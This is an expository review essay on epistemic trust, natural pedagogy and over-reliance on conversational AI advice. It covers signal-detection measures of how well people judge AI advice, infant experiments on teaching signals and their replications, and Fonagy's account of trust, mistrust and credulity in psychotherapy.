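# Epistemic trust, natural pedagogy and over-trust in conversational AI

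## What do epistemic trust, natural pedagogy and over-trust mean?

Epistemic trust is a person's willingness to treat what someone communicates as true, personally relevant and usable in other situations. Philosophers and sociologists developed the idea first, and clinical and developmental psychologists later used it to explain how people learn from one another and why some find that so hard. Over-trust comes from a different field, the study of how people work with machines, and means trusting a source more than its reliability warrants. Chatbots have brought the two fields together. Jaidka and Cai (2026), in *Why we believe chatbots*, put ChatGPT's audience in mid-2025 at roughly 700 million people a week, who get one fluent answer instead of a list of sources to compare.

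Both fields start from the problem that people learn most of what they know from others and often cannot check it. *Disruption of Epistemic Trust in Borderline Personality Disorder* (2025) gives the example of a child, who cannot work out what a hammer is for by looking at it. Adults are in much the same position with a prescription or a tax rule. People who insisted on checking everything would learn very little, but believing everything would let anyone mistaken or dishonest mislead them.

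### Teaching and the signals that announce it

Natural pedagogy is the theory, proposed by the developmental psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely, that humans have evolved to teach, and to learn general knowledge, through communication addressed to the learner. *Natural pedagogy* (Csibra and Gergely, 2009) uses the example of a milk carton. When someone shows you how to open one carton, you learn how to open all cartons of that kind. A learner who only watched, without being taught, would need to see many cartons opened to justify that generalisation, but a pupil can assume that the teacher has picked out what is worth generalising. Csibra and Gergely add that this shortcut depends heavily on the teacher's cooperation and goodwill, which is also its weakness. Experimenters disagree about whether infants really do learn more this way.

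A learner needs to know when they are being taught. An ostensive cue is a signal that shows someone a communication is meant for them, such as eye contact or a contingent reply (one that responds to what the other person just did). Fisher, Zilcha-Mano and Fonagy (2022), in *Conceptualizing Epistemic Trust in Psychotherapy*, also list taking turns and using the listener's name. If a colleague catches your eye, says your name and then opens the office printer's side panel, you conclude that this is how to clear a paper jam. Without those cues, you would only have seen her open a panel. A text chatbot can't make eye contact, but it answers each message in turn and can use the user's name.

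Epistemic trust is the state in which a person accepts such lessons. Peter Fonagy, a psychoanalyst and clinical psychologist, and his colleagues extend the idea to adults, who they argue open up to a speaker once they feel understood. They also describe two ways trust can go wrong. Epistemic mistrust is a standing tendency to reject what others communicate or to suspect their motives, and epistemic credulity is a standing tendency to accept it with too little scrutiny. *Development and validation of a self-report measure of epistemic trust* (Campbell, Tanzer and colleagues, 2021) presents a questionnaire for all three. Mistrustful respondents agree that putting too much faith in people's words gets you hurt, and credulous ones say they are easily talked out of an earlier view. In two British samples, of 500 and 705 adults, trust, mistrust and credulity were separate but correlated factors.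 Credulity is therefore more than a high level of trust, and Campbell and colleagues describe patients who are high in both credulity and mistrust.

The term can lose some of this meaning when researchers apply it to AI. *Predicting Engagement With Conversational Agents in Mental Health Therapy* (2025), a survey study, describes epistemic trust as a tendency to believe communicated information and to consider its source reliable. This description omits the information's relevance to oneself and its use in other situations, which are most of what separates epistemic trust from plain belief.

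### Vigilance

Epistemic vigilance means checking whether a speaker is competent and honest and whether what they say is plausible. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people need these checks because interests conflict. Other people's interests seldom match ours exactly, and it sometimes serves them better to tell us something false. If competence were the only worry, we might do well to believe others blindly, since they are wrong about as often as we are and know things we do not. A buyer who asks a car dealer about the gearbox has to wonder both whether the dealer would know of a fault and whether he would admit it.

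On this view, people can be vigilant and still trust others, as long as the trust isn't blind. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street. People walk without fear because each of them casually monitors where the others are heading, and they pay closer attention when somebody behaves oddly.

Some psychologists think instead that people believe a statement first and check it afterwards, if at all. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. When a distraction coincided with the signal, participants later tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues doubt that this result shows much, since participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. When Hasson and colleagues ran a similar experiment with statements that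 would mean something to the reader if false, such as that Patrick is a good father, the automatic acceptance disappeared. I think this matters for research on AI advice, because many experiments use general-knowledge questions, on which participants may be less guarded than they would be about their own health or money.

[Correction to the sentence above, which came out garbled. It should read: "Many experiments on AI advice use general-knowledge questions, on which participants may be less guarded than they would be about their own health or money."]

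### Minds, and things people credit with minds

Checking a speaker's honesty only makes sense if the speaker has aims. Mentalizing is understanding one's own and others' behaviour in terms of thoughts, feelings and intentions, as when a friend goes quiet at dinner and you wonder whether your joke hurt them. An intentional agent is anything people see as acting on beliefs and aims. An intentional communicator is an intentional agent that people also see as wanting to inform its audience.

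Mind attribution means crediting a system with mental capacities, whether or not it has them. It has two separable dimensions, intelligence (the capacity to think and plan) and experience (the capacity to feel). A driver may say that the satnav knows a better route without thinking that it minds being ignored. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), 410 American adults rated ChatGPT on twenty mental states, from 1 to 100. Ratings averaged 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Designers can encourage such attributions with anthropomorphic cues, which are humanlike features such as a voice, a name or the word "I".

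A person can think a chess engine is brilliant without believing that it wants to tell anyone anything. A study that collects only ratings of intelligence therefore does not test whether people see the machine as a teacher.

### Four outcomes that studies often mix

Self-reported trust is the easiest outcome to measure but the least reliable guide to behavior. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, from reliance, which is acting on that party's advice. It notes that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system. Jaidka and Cai cite a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries in which two thirds used AI regularly but less than half were willing to trust it.

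Advice-taking is a behavioural measure of how often a person changes an answer to match advice that disagrees with it. In an experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, participants judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer. They switched on 58% of disagreements, but their accuracy rose only from 62.7% to 63.1%, because the advice, which actually came from earlier participants, was right only about 62% of the time.

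Remembering what a source taught is a separate matter. Csibra and Gergely describe learning as acquiring new information and using it later, so a test of learning has to take place after the advice is no longer on the screen. A tourist can copy out a translated phrase and forget it by evening. People's own sense of having learned is a poor substitute for such a test. Jaidka and Cai describe an experiment in the United States and India in which people who explored political information through a chatbot reported more confidence and larger knowledge gains than people who saw a static list of results. But those whose chatbot used a search system based on GPT-4o became worse at spotting misinformation.

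Following a source can show over-trust only when the source is wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a strict behavioural definition of over-reliance, in which a user gives a right answer, receives wrong advice and then changes the answer. The first answer has to be recorded to distinguish users misled by the advice from those who would have erred anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that eight reported how often users agreed with the AI and eight reported how often they switched their answers. Neither measure distinguishes right advice from wrong advice.

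The harm can go beyond a wrong answer. In the second study of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice lowered the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points, made people about 16 points less likely to withhold judgement, and raised their confidence by about 46 points on a 100-point scale.

### One hundred disagreements

Suppose an AI disagrees with a user on 100 questions, each with two possible answers. The AI is right on 70 of them, so the user's first answer is right on the other 30. User A switches to the AI's answer on 56 of the 70 and 24 of the 30, which is 80% of both the good and the bad advice, and ends with 56 + 6 = 62 right answers. User B switches on 63 of the 70 but only 9 of the 30, and ends with 63 + 21 = 84.

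The two users switched a similar number of times, 80 and 72, but they differ in discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad. User A has none and could have got the same result by switching at random. Switching also depends on the criterion, a person's general readiness to accept advice whatever its quality.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measure both with signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to distinguish two things from their tendency to favour one answer. H is the share of correct advice a person accepts, and F is the share of wrong advice they accept. Discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F) and the criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means the person does not distinguish correct advice from wrong advice, and a negative c means they lean towards accepting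 advice. The table adds a version of each user who has become more willing to accept advice but no better at judging it.

| | Good advice accepted (of 70) | Bad advice accepted (of 30) | Right at the end | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 56 | 24 | 62 | 0 | −0.8 |
| User A, readier to accept | 63 | 27 | 66 | 0 | −1.3 |
| User B | 63 | 9 | 84 | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| User B, readier to accept | 66 | 12 | 84 | 1.8 | −0.7 |

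When the criterion shifts, users accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. User A's score improves because the AI is right in most of these disagreements, but A also accepts more errors. User B gains three right answers and loses three, so B's score stays the same even though B accepts a third more errors.

People can lean towards either rejecting or accepting an AI's advice. Across ten datasets, from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes, Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with an AI adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of those where it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, so these people were poor judges of advice and reluctant to take it. An experiment in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) found the opposite leaning. According to Futurism's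 *Just Giving Up*, its 359 participants followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, giving a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about −1.1. The comparison is rough because, as Shaw told PsyPost in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, the rates in this experiment cover only occasions when participants chose to open the chat, and people may open it when they are least sure of themselves. Even so, the two groups differ far more in their readiness to accept advice than in their ability to judge it.

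The number of errors a person accepts is not enough to determine how much they should have trusted the AI. If User A cannot tell good advice from bad, the best policy is to accept all of it, which yields 70 right answers and 30 errors. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines over-reliance as following the AI in more disagreements than an ideally rational person with the same information would. By that standard User A, at 80%, follows the AI too little, although the stricter count gives 24 cases of over-reliance. Researchers use the term calibration for the match between how much a person trusts a source and how reliable the source is, and the example shows why one number cannot capture it.

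### Learning and error

This raises the questions of whether seeing an AI system as an agent makes people learn more from it, and whether they also accept more of its errors as a result.

Natural pedagogy gives some reason to expect that the answer to the question about learning is yes, provided that people believe the machine is addressing them with something worth knowing. The answer to the question about errors is harder to predict. A learner who assumes a teacher is helpful may be less vigilant, but an agent can also have its own motives, and vigilance about honesty exists to deal with those. An experiment could answer both questions by keeping the advice the same and changing only what people believe about its source. It would have to include both right and wrong advice, and test people again later, counting the falsehoods they retained separately from the facts.

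## Do signals of teaching make infants learn more?

Infants are a good test of natural pedagogy because they have had little time to learn what a lesson is. Most experiments for and against the theory use babies in their first year, who sit on a parent's lap and watch a screen while a camera records where they look.

### What infants are supposed to do

Csibra and Gergely claim that when someone addresses infants, they notice, expect that person to be referring to something, and look for it. They also claim that infants treat what the person shows them as true of a whole kind of thing, not just of one object at one moment.

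The proposed signals are eye contact, contingent turn-taking and infant-directed speech, the high, sing-song voice adults use with babies. Newborns prefer faces that look straight at them to faces with averted eyes, and they prefer infant-directed speech even when their parents are deaf. *Communicative mind-reading in preverbal infants* concluded that 13-month-olds who watched two agents take turns exchanging unfamiliar signals understood the exchange as a transfer of information. Csibra, in *Recognizing Communicative Intentions in Infancy*, argues that babies can tell a message is for them before they can work out what it is about, much as a tourist can tell that a policeman is waving at him without knowing why.

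Some of the evidence that infants expect communication to refer to something comes from an experiment in which a woman on a screen greeted eight-month-olds and then looked behind one of two barriers. When an object came into view, the infants' looking showed that they had expected it to be where she looked. Thirteen-month-olds who saw someone point and heard "It's a spoon!" expected a spoon, but not if someone else had spoken the words.

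Csibra and Gergely see the claim about general knowledge as what sets their theory apart. In an experiment they cite, 18-month-olds watched someone show that they liked or disliked an object. If the person had addressed them, the infants expected other people to feel the same way. Otherwise, they treated the reaction as that person's own taste.

### Why it pays to assume a teacher

Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths modeled this kind of learning mathematically. They start from Bayes' rule, P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h). Belief in a hypothesis h after seeing evidence d depends on how likely d was if h is true and how plausible h was beforehand. In their model, a teacher chooses the evidence most likely to lead the learner to the truth, and the learner takes that choice into account. Teaching therefore changes P(d | h) even when the evidence is the same.

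Suppose a toy squeaks and may also light up. A child thinks it is equally likely to do only the first or both, and then hears it squeak. If someone knocked the toy by accident, the probability of a squeak was 1 if the toy only squeaks and 0.5 if it does both, since the knock could as easily have set off the light. The child's belief that the toy only squeaks rises from 0.5 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.67.

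Now suppose a helpful teacher made the toy squeak, and would show both functions nine times in ten if the toy had two. In the remaining one time in ten, the teacher would be as likely to show only the light as only the squeak, so the probability of seeing only the squeak from a toy that does both is 0.05. Belief in "squeaks only" rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.025) = 0.95, because the teacher's failure to show a light is evidence that the toy doesn't have one.

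The same inference misleads a child who is wrong about the source.

| Who makes the toy squeak | Chance of seeing only the squeak if the toy does both | Justified belief in "squeaks only" | Belief of a child who assumes a helpful teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A helpful teacher | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Someone careless, who shows either function at random | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Someone who wants to hide the light | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

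If half of 200 toys only squeak and the other half also light up, the careless person gets a squeak from 150 of them. Of those 150, 50 also light up, but the trusting child would expect about 7. If the person is hiding the light, a squeak is no evidence of whether the toy also lights up. In both cases, the child calculates correctly from a wrong assumption about the person. Eye contact doesn't correct that assumption, because people with something to hide can make eye contact too.

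Children seem to consider who chose the examples they learn from. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (Zsoldos and Király, 2025) describes an experiment by Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum in which a teacher gave one new name to three identical objects. Children then used the name only for objects exactly like those. When the children picked the three objects themselves, they used the name more broadly, as if the match had been a coincidence.

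Under the model, any evidence that someone is trying to help is enough. The model doesn't depend on eye contact or an inborn response to it, so it could be right even if natural pedagogy is wrong.

### Three experiments in favour

In *Gaze following in human infants depends on communicative signals*, Senju and Csibra (2008) showed six-month-olds videos of an actor turning towards one of two objects. The infants followed her gaze if she had first looked at them or greeted them in infant-directed speech. They did not reliably follow it when an animation over her face had caught their attention instead.

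Yoon, Johnson and Csibra (2008) tested what infants remember about an object, using a set-up that Silverstein, Gliga and colleagues (2019) describe in *Probing communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants*. Twenty-four nine-month-olds watched videos in which an actress said "Hey baby!", made eye contact and pointed at an object. In other videos she looked only at the object, spoke as if to an adult and reached for it. Screens then hid the object for a few seconds, and when they opened it was unchanged, in a new place, or replaced by a different object. Infants tend to look longer at what surprises them. After the greeting they looked longer when the object had been replaced, and after the reach they looked longer when it had been moved. Csibra and Gergely propose that an object's appearance helps identify others of its kind, whereas its position on a table matters only for the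 moment.

In *Ostensive signals support learning from novel attention cues during infancy*, Wu, Tummeltshammer and colleagues (2014) paired a signal of teaching with a non-social cue. Eight-month-olds saw two identical animated objects in opposite corners of a screen while a sound played and a red square flashed around one of the objects. Later, the sound played while the screen showed four empty frames. Babies who had learned the link should look at the corner where the red square had appeared with that sound.

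Sixteen infants first saw a woman's face say "Hi baby, look at this!" without turning towards either object. In the test, they spent 41% of their looking time on the correct corner and 16% on the corner that had held the identical, unmarked object. Sixteen others saw no face and spent 27% on the correct corner, close to the 25% expected by chance. Seventeen saw two Sesame Street puppets talking to each other and spent 36% on the correct corner, but did not reliably focus on it. In a second phase, with new objects and no face or puppets, the face, no-face and puppet groups spent 47%, 26% and 37% of their looking time on the correct corner.

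The groups were small, and infants learned nearly as well from the puppets as from the face. A human face also differs from a pair of puppets in many ways besides whom it addresses. Still, infants in all three groups looked at the marked object for about the same length of time while the square was flashing, so differences in looking time do not explain why one group learned more.

### When teaching leads children astray

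If infants treat demonstrations as lessons, they should make mistakes when no lesson is intended. Jean Piaget described a possible example. An experimenter repeatedly hides a toy in container A, then hides it in container B while the baby watches, and the baby still searches in A. In *Infants' perseverative search errors are induced by pragmatic misinterpretation* (2008), József Topál and colleagues noted that experimenters normally talk to and look at babies during this game. When the experimenter hid the toy without these signals, ten-month-olds' errors fell from 81% to 41%. On Topál's account, the signals lead babies to mistake the game for a lesson about where such toys belong.

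Other explanations fit the same figures. Spencer, Dineva and Smith (2009), in *Comment on "Infants' Perseverative Search Errors Are Induced by Pragmatic Misinterpretation"*, reproduced the babies' behaviour in a computer simulation by assuming that babies store locations more weakly when someone is being sociable. A friendly face may distract a baby from the toy. Topál, Gergely and colleagues (2009), in *Differential sensitivity to human communication in dogs, wolves and human infants*, found that dogs also searched in the wrong place, on 75% of trials with communicative signals, 39% without them and 17% when no person was involved. A dog has little use for general knowledge about containers, so the error alone can't show that babies think they are acquiring it. The 41% error rate that remained in babies without communicative signals must also have some other cause.

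Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues (2011) also found a drawback to teaching. They gave preschoolers a toy with several hidden functions. An adult taught some of the children one function, while others saw an adult set it off, seemingly by accident. The children who were taught played mostly with that function and discovered fewer of the others.

Zsoldos and Király repeated part of this work in Hungary with 148 children aged four to six and a toy that had four functions. For some children, the experimenter taught one function, saying, "This is how this toy can be played with!" For others, the experimenter showed the function and then broke off, claiming to have forgotten to finish something. The children then played alone. Those who had been taught spent 52% of their playing time on the function they had seen, compared with 29% after the interruption. They also tried fewer different actions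 (an average of 4.4, compared with 6.2) and found fewer of the other three functions (an average of 0.7, compared with 1.3).

Zsoldos and Király also let some children discover a function themselves, then told them that this was how to play with the toy. These children spent as much time on that function as children who had watched a demonstration, but they also tried 5.8 different actions on average. The adult's words alone did not seem to stop them from exploring. The evidence is weaker for how many functions children discovered than for how many actions they tried. The planned comparisons of discoveries across the four groups missed the corrected threshold for significance, although children who had watched the lesson did find fewer functions than 20 children who had been left to play.

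The children in these experiments wrongly assumed that a teacher would have mentioned anything else worth knowing, although the adults told them nothing false. Zsoldos and Király also cite experiments closer to over-trust, in which children kept using an inefficient method that an adult had taught them, even though they had seen someone use a better one without teaching it.

### Repeating the memory experiment

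Silverstein and colleagues tried twice to reproduce the result of Yoon, Johnson and Csibra. In the original videos, the pointing hand stayed on screen for 6.8 seconds and the reaching hand for 4.5. That difference alone might have affected what infants remembered, so Silverstein and colleagues made the times equal. In their first attempt, with 24 infants, first looks were longer at replaced objects whether or not the actress had addressed the baby.

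Csibra then told the replication team that the original report had misstated how long the object stayed hidden (three seconds, not five) and that they had misread the rule for excluding inattentive babies. The team corrected both errors and tried again. They had to test 79 infants to get 24 who met the rule, and found no sign that these infants remembered either the object or its place. The data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. That is moderate evidence against the original finding, though samples of 24 could easily miss an effect smaller than the one first reported.

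Other laboratories have had more success, though their results differ awkwardly from the original. Yuko Okumura and colleagues (2016) showed objects to 28 nine-month-olds in person. *業績説明書*, Okumura's Japanese summary of this research, reports that infants who had eye contact noticed only when the object was replaced, while infants without it noticed both replacement and movement. Eye contact did not help infants remember anything more, and it apparently made them less likely to remember the location. Two experiments with adults, on 24 and 80 people, found the same loss.

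*Direct and Observed Joint Attention Modulate 9-Month-Old Infants' Object Encoding* (Thiele, Kalinke and colleagues, 2023) provides the best recent support for the idea that signals of teaching make infants learn more. In the study, 36 infants saw an adult look either at them or to the side before turning to an object. After eye contact, infants' first look at a replaced object lasted 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 1.0 second for an unchanged one. Without eye contact, the averages were 1.4 and 1.0 seconds. The researchers had named total looking time in advance as their main measure, and the result for it fell just short of significance (p = 0.05002).

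Thiele and colleagues then showed another 36 infants two adults who made eye contact with each other but never looked at the baby, and found the same pattern. This makes the memory effect more believable but weakens the case for natural pedagogy, which ties the effect to communication meant for the learner.

Even if every replication succeeded, these experiments would not show that signals of teaching help infants generalise. The infants only had to notice that someone had swapped a toy, not infer that all toys of that sort share some property. Work with older children is more relevant, such as the experiment on likes and dislikes. In another experiment that Zsoldos and Király cite, an adult switched on a lamp with her head. Children were more likely to copy this odd method if she had addressed them, and otherwise tended just to switch the lamp on.

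### Is it teaching, or just attention?

Eye contact also attracts attention, which alone might explain its effects. In *Is ostension any more than attention?*, Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014) showed 22 six-month-olds an actor who looked at the baby, nodded, shivered with her eyes down, or did nothing before turning to an object. Infants followed her gaze after she looked at them and after she shivered, but not after she did nothing. Szufnarowska and colleagues concluded that a central claim of natural pedagogy was false, because a shiver holds a baby's attention without communicating anything.

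Csibra, Senju and colleagues replied in an online comment, which they republished as *For the record* after the journal removed it. The experiment is weak support for either side, because the results for eye contact and for shivering both only just passed a lenient one-tailed test. *Learning Process of Gaze Following* (Ishikawa, Senju and Itakura, 2020) reports that the same research group later found six-month-olds following gaze equally well after eye contact, shivering or no signal, which is a problem for both theories. The infants looked longest at the shivering actor but followed her gaze no more than in the other conditions.

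But looking time may be a poor measure of attention. Ishikawa and colleagues describe an experiment in which ten-month-olds followed an actor's gaze more often than chance only after eye contact. The infants looked at the actor's face for equally long in every condition, but eye contact raised their heart rate, and a higher heart rate predicted gaze following. Eye contact seems to rouse babies in a way that a shiver does not. This arousal could be how a signal of teaching works, or it could be a simpler response to a face.

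The most useful experiment in this dispute, by Okumura and colleagues (2020), tested looking and learning separately in 140 nine-month-olds, far more infants than in any experiment above. Signals of teaching and merely eye-catching signals both made infants follow an adult's gaze, but eye-catching signals alone were not enough for them to learn about the object. Similarly, Wu's flashing square drew every group's eyes, but only the babies who had seen the greeting clearly learned from it. Twelve-month-olds watching a robot show a similar gap between looking and learning. Critics are therefore right that babies will follow a gaze without a signal of teaching, but their experiments on gaze don't show that such signals are useless for learning.

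### Inherited or learned?

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes accepts that humans are unusually receptive to teaching but doubts that they inherit a special adaptation for it. In her view, people are born with general tendencies to bond with others and learn from them, and acquire the rest through culture. For example, a baby whose mother usually makes eye contact before showing it something interesting has good reason to start paying attention to eye contact.

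Ishikawa and colleagues built a simulation of how this could happen. Their simulated infant gets a reward for looking at the same object as an adult. It always earns the reward if it follows the adult's gaze, and earns it half the time if it looks at random. Communicative signals raise the reward the infant expects and make it more alert, so it learns faster. By about 1,750 trials it has learned the value of following gaze, and then does so about 75% of the time with or without a signal. That would help explain why experiments disagree, since babies with different histories would depend on the signals to different degrees. But the researchers chose the rewards, so the simulation shows only that learning could produce this behaviour.

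Evidence from other cultures does little to settle whether infants' response to teaching signals is inherited or learned. Researchers repeated the gaze-following experiment with infants aged five to seven months in Vanuatu, in the South Pacific, and again found that infants followed gaze after communicative signals. The effect therefore doesn't depend on Western parenting. Csibra and Gergely also argue that anthropologists who report no teaching in traditional societies are looking for verbal explanation and overlooking demonstration, and the recordings in *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* include two- and three-year-olds teaching babies. These findings fit an inherited adaptation, but they also fit Heyes's view if adults everywhere address babies, because five months is plenty of time for infants to learn what usually follows when they are addressed.

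Çetinçelik, Rowland and Snijders (2021), in *Do the Eyes Have It?*, reviewed 77 papers on infants and eye gaze and took a cautious position between the two views. They think eye contact probably helps learning more than other attention-grabbing cues do, but they found few studies that compare them directly. They also think babies are at first just interested in eyes, and start to treat a look as referring to something only between about nine and twelve months.

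Csibra and Gergely's claim that infants are sensitive early on to being addressed is well supported, wherever that sensitivity comes from. Infants also come to expect that a person's gaze refers to something, but they don't need a signal of teaching to follow it. The third claim, that infants treat lessons as general knowledge, has some support in the second year of life and little in the first. The pedagogical inference model has better support, at least for preschoolers, who draw stronger conclusions from a demonstration when they think someone is teaching them.

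Natural pedagogy also gives little reason to expect these signals to work as strongly on adults. Ishikawa and Itakura (2024), in *The development of social learning*, argue that the signals' effect fades with age. Toddlers of 20 months follow gaze equally well with and without eye contact, and two-year-olds imitate an adult equally often whether or not the adult interacts with them. Eye contact did not change how adults' attention followed another person's gaze, although the two memory experiments suggest that some influence remains.

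Children's selectivity about whom to learn from lasts longer than the effect of teaching signals. Eight-month-olds look longer in the direction a face is turned if that face has always been right than if it has been right one time in four. Infants of 14 to 16 months are less likely to follow the gaze of someone who has acted delighted over an empty box. Children between four and seven still prefer to copy a competent person. Three-year-olds copied the person who used a tool in the normal way whether or not that person had addressed them.

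## How does Fonagy explain when adults accept what they are told?

If eye contact and a friendly greeting lose much of their influence as children grow, adults need another way to decide whom to learn from. Peter Fonagy proposes that they become willing to learn from people who seem to understand them. He developed the idea with Patrick Luyten, Chloe Campbell and Elizabeth Allison, and he and Allison applied it to psychotherapy in a 2014 article, *The role of mentalizing and epistemic trust in the therapeutic relationship*.

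Fonagy and his colleagues wanted to explain two observations about psychotherapy. The first is that very different treatments work about equally well. *Epistemic Trust, Psychopathology and the Great Psychotherapy Debate* (Fonagy, Luyten and colleagues, 2014) begins with decades of meta-analyses that found almost no clinically meaningful differences between evidence-based therapies, so patients may be benefiting from something the therapies share. The second is that some patients understand everything their therapist says and still don't change. *What we have changed our minds about* (Fonagy, Luyten and colleagues, 2017) describes people with personality disorders who understand what a therapist tells them but cannot treat it as relevant to themselves or use it anywhere else.

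### From feeling understood to learning

Fonagy and colleagues extend their account from infants to adults by arguing that anyone who gives a teaching signal is treating the listener as someone with a mind and will of their own. In their view, an adult does this by looking a baby in the eye, waiting for its turn to respond or calling it by name. They interpret smiling and imitation the same way, since an adult who copies a baby's expression has clearly noticed the baby. If recognition is what makes these signals work, adults need evidence that the speaker sees them as a particular person, but they don't need a sing-song voice. The best evidence is that the speaker has grasped what they think and feel, which is why Fonagy counts feeling understood as an ostensive cue. Fisher and colleagues likewise propose that a meeting of minds can make people willing to learn at any age.

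A man might tell his therapist that he has just walked out of his third job in two years. The therapist first has to mentalize, which here means working out how leaving looked to him. She might suggest that he felt like a schoolboy when his manager corrected him in front of his coworkers, and that leaving was the one thing he could still decide for himself.

If she is right, the man recognises himself in her description. He has to mentalize too, because he must have some idea of what he felt and notice that she has seen it. He then becomes less vigilant. Fonagy holds that people are wary by default, because anyone could exploit a listener who was always open, and that they relax when they have a sign that it is safe.

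The therapist now adds that the patient tends to leave before anyone can reject him. The patient accepts this as true and about him, and he remembers it when he is next tempted to walk out on an employer or his wife. Without the earlier steps, he might have understood the same sentence but not used it.

Fisher and colleagues divide the process into three parts: the patient shares an experience, patient and therapist look at it together while acknowledging each other's point of view (the "we-mode"), and the patient learns something that applies elsewhere. They treat epistemic trust as partly a stable trait and partly a state that can change within a relationship. A patient who arrives with little of it may therefore gain some in therapy and go on to learn from friends and colleagues. That would explain why rival therapies do equally well, if each gets patients learning from other people again.

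### How childhood is supposed to shape trust

The theory traces differences between adults largely to their early relationships. According to a feature from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, infants' mentalizing develops well when they find that a caregiver accurately sees them as thinking and feeling beings. Secure attachment, a child's confidence that a caregiver will respond when needed, also brings a steady supply of ostensive cues, and the child comes to expect that other people's communications are worth having. Campbell and colleagues cite a study by Kathleen Corriveau and colleagues that linked children's security in infancy with their later trust in what their mothers told them.

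It is sensible for a child to mistrust a hostile caregiver, because advice from someone who wishes you harm is usually worth refusing. *Disruption of Epistemic Trust in Borderline Personality Disorder* likewise treats such mistrust as a possible way of avoiding serious mistakes. It becomes a problem when the child grows up and mistrusts teachers, friends and therapists in the same way. People who reject most of what they hear also have few chances to find out that some of it was right.

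Adversity may also do damage by weakening mentalizing. Someone who struggles to read other people may not notice when someone understands them. Fonagy and colleagues describe a loop in which misreading people leads to quarrels, and the strong emotion that follows makes people even harder to read. They cite a study of 5,000 adults in which maltreatment by parents was associated with differences in inferring mental states, while memory for faces was relatively unaffected.

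Campbell and colleagues connect credulity in adults who had bad childhoods with a weak sense of agency. Abuse and neglect both disregard the child's own point of view, and an adult who is unsure what they think has little basis for questioning what others tell them. In the first of their British samples, people who felt less able to cope with difficulties scored higher on credulity (the correlation between feeling able to cope and credulity was −0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one).

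A person can also be both mistrustful and credulous. Fonagy calls the most rigid condition epistemic petrification, in which people can't revise their beliefs in light of what others tell them (*Epistemic Petrification and the Restoration of Epistemic Trust*, 2015). Campbell and colleagues suggest that it may result when low trust combines with high mistrust and high credulity. Such people suspect almost everyone but are still easily misled by misinformation because they are poor at judging whom to believe.

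Fonagy no longer explains epistemic trust by attachment alone. In 2017 he and his colleagues began to treat attachment style as only one of the things children learn from their surroundings, partly because research had found weaker links between infancy and later life than early studies suggested. They also expect genes to affect how receptive people are to ostensive cues.

### One piece of advice, three listeners

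Suppose a therapist tells each of three patients, "When your sister doesn't answer a message, you decide she is angry. You could ask her instead."

The trusting patient considers whether the therapist is right, remembers that her sister was working night shifts the last time it happened, and asks her. A month later she catches herself making the same assumption about her boss. The mistrustful patient could repeat the advice word for word, but he wonders why the therapist is taking his sister's side, concludes that she is bored with the subject, and does nothing. The credulous patient asks her sister that evening. The next day a friend tells her that only weak people ask, so she stops answering her sister's messages.

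Now suppose the therapist has misjudged the situation, and the sister really is angry and has made threats. The trusting patient objects, because she was weighing the advice all along. The mistrustful patient ignores it and stays safe, but only by luck, since he ignored the good advice too. The credulous patient sends the message. In signal detection terms, the mistrustful patient applies a strict criterion for accepting advice and the credulous patient applies a lax one, while trust in Fonagy's sense also requires the ability to discriminate between good advice and bad. A petrified patient might dismiss the therapist and then obey the friend.

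### Measuring trust with a questionnaire

For years the theory had little supporting data, partly because researchers had no practical way to measure epistemic trust in large groups. Campbell and colleagues wrote 60 statements, which expert judges reduced to 18. These fitted the intended pattern poorly, so the researchers dropped the weakest item from each scale. The resulting Epistemic Trust, Mistrust and Credulity Questionnaire has 15 items, five for each scale, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One trust item asks whether people take in information more readily from a person who knows them well. When 411 people answered again three weeks later, their new scores correlated with their old ones at about 0.7 on each scale, so the answers are fairly stable.

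The results for mistrust and credulity largely matched the theory's predictions. Both were higher in people who reported childhood abuse or neglect and in people who had difficulty understanding mental states. Mistrust and credulity also statistically accounted for part of the link between these childhood experiences and current symptoms. Trust was lower in people who reported neglect but had no reliable link with physical or sexual abuse. Campbell and colleagues find this plausible, because a neglected child lacks the experience of being understood that trust is supposed to develop from.

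They also divided the first sample by attachment style, using median splits on anxiety about relationships and avoidance of closeness. People above the median on both, whom they call fearful, had low trust and the highest mistrust and credulity, the profile they associate with petrification. This group included 178 of the 499 people classified. A median split is bound to put many ordinary people in the extreme groups, so the result describes a general tendency rather than a clinical condition.

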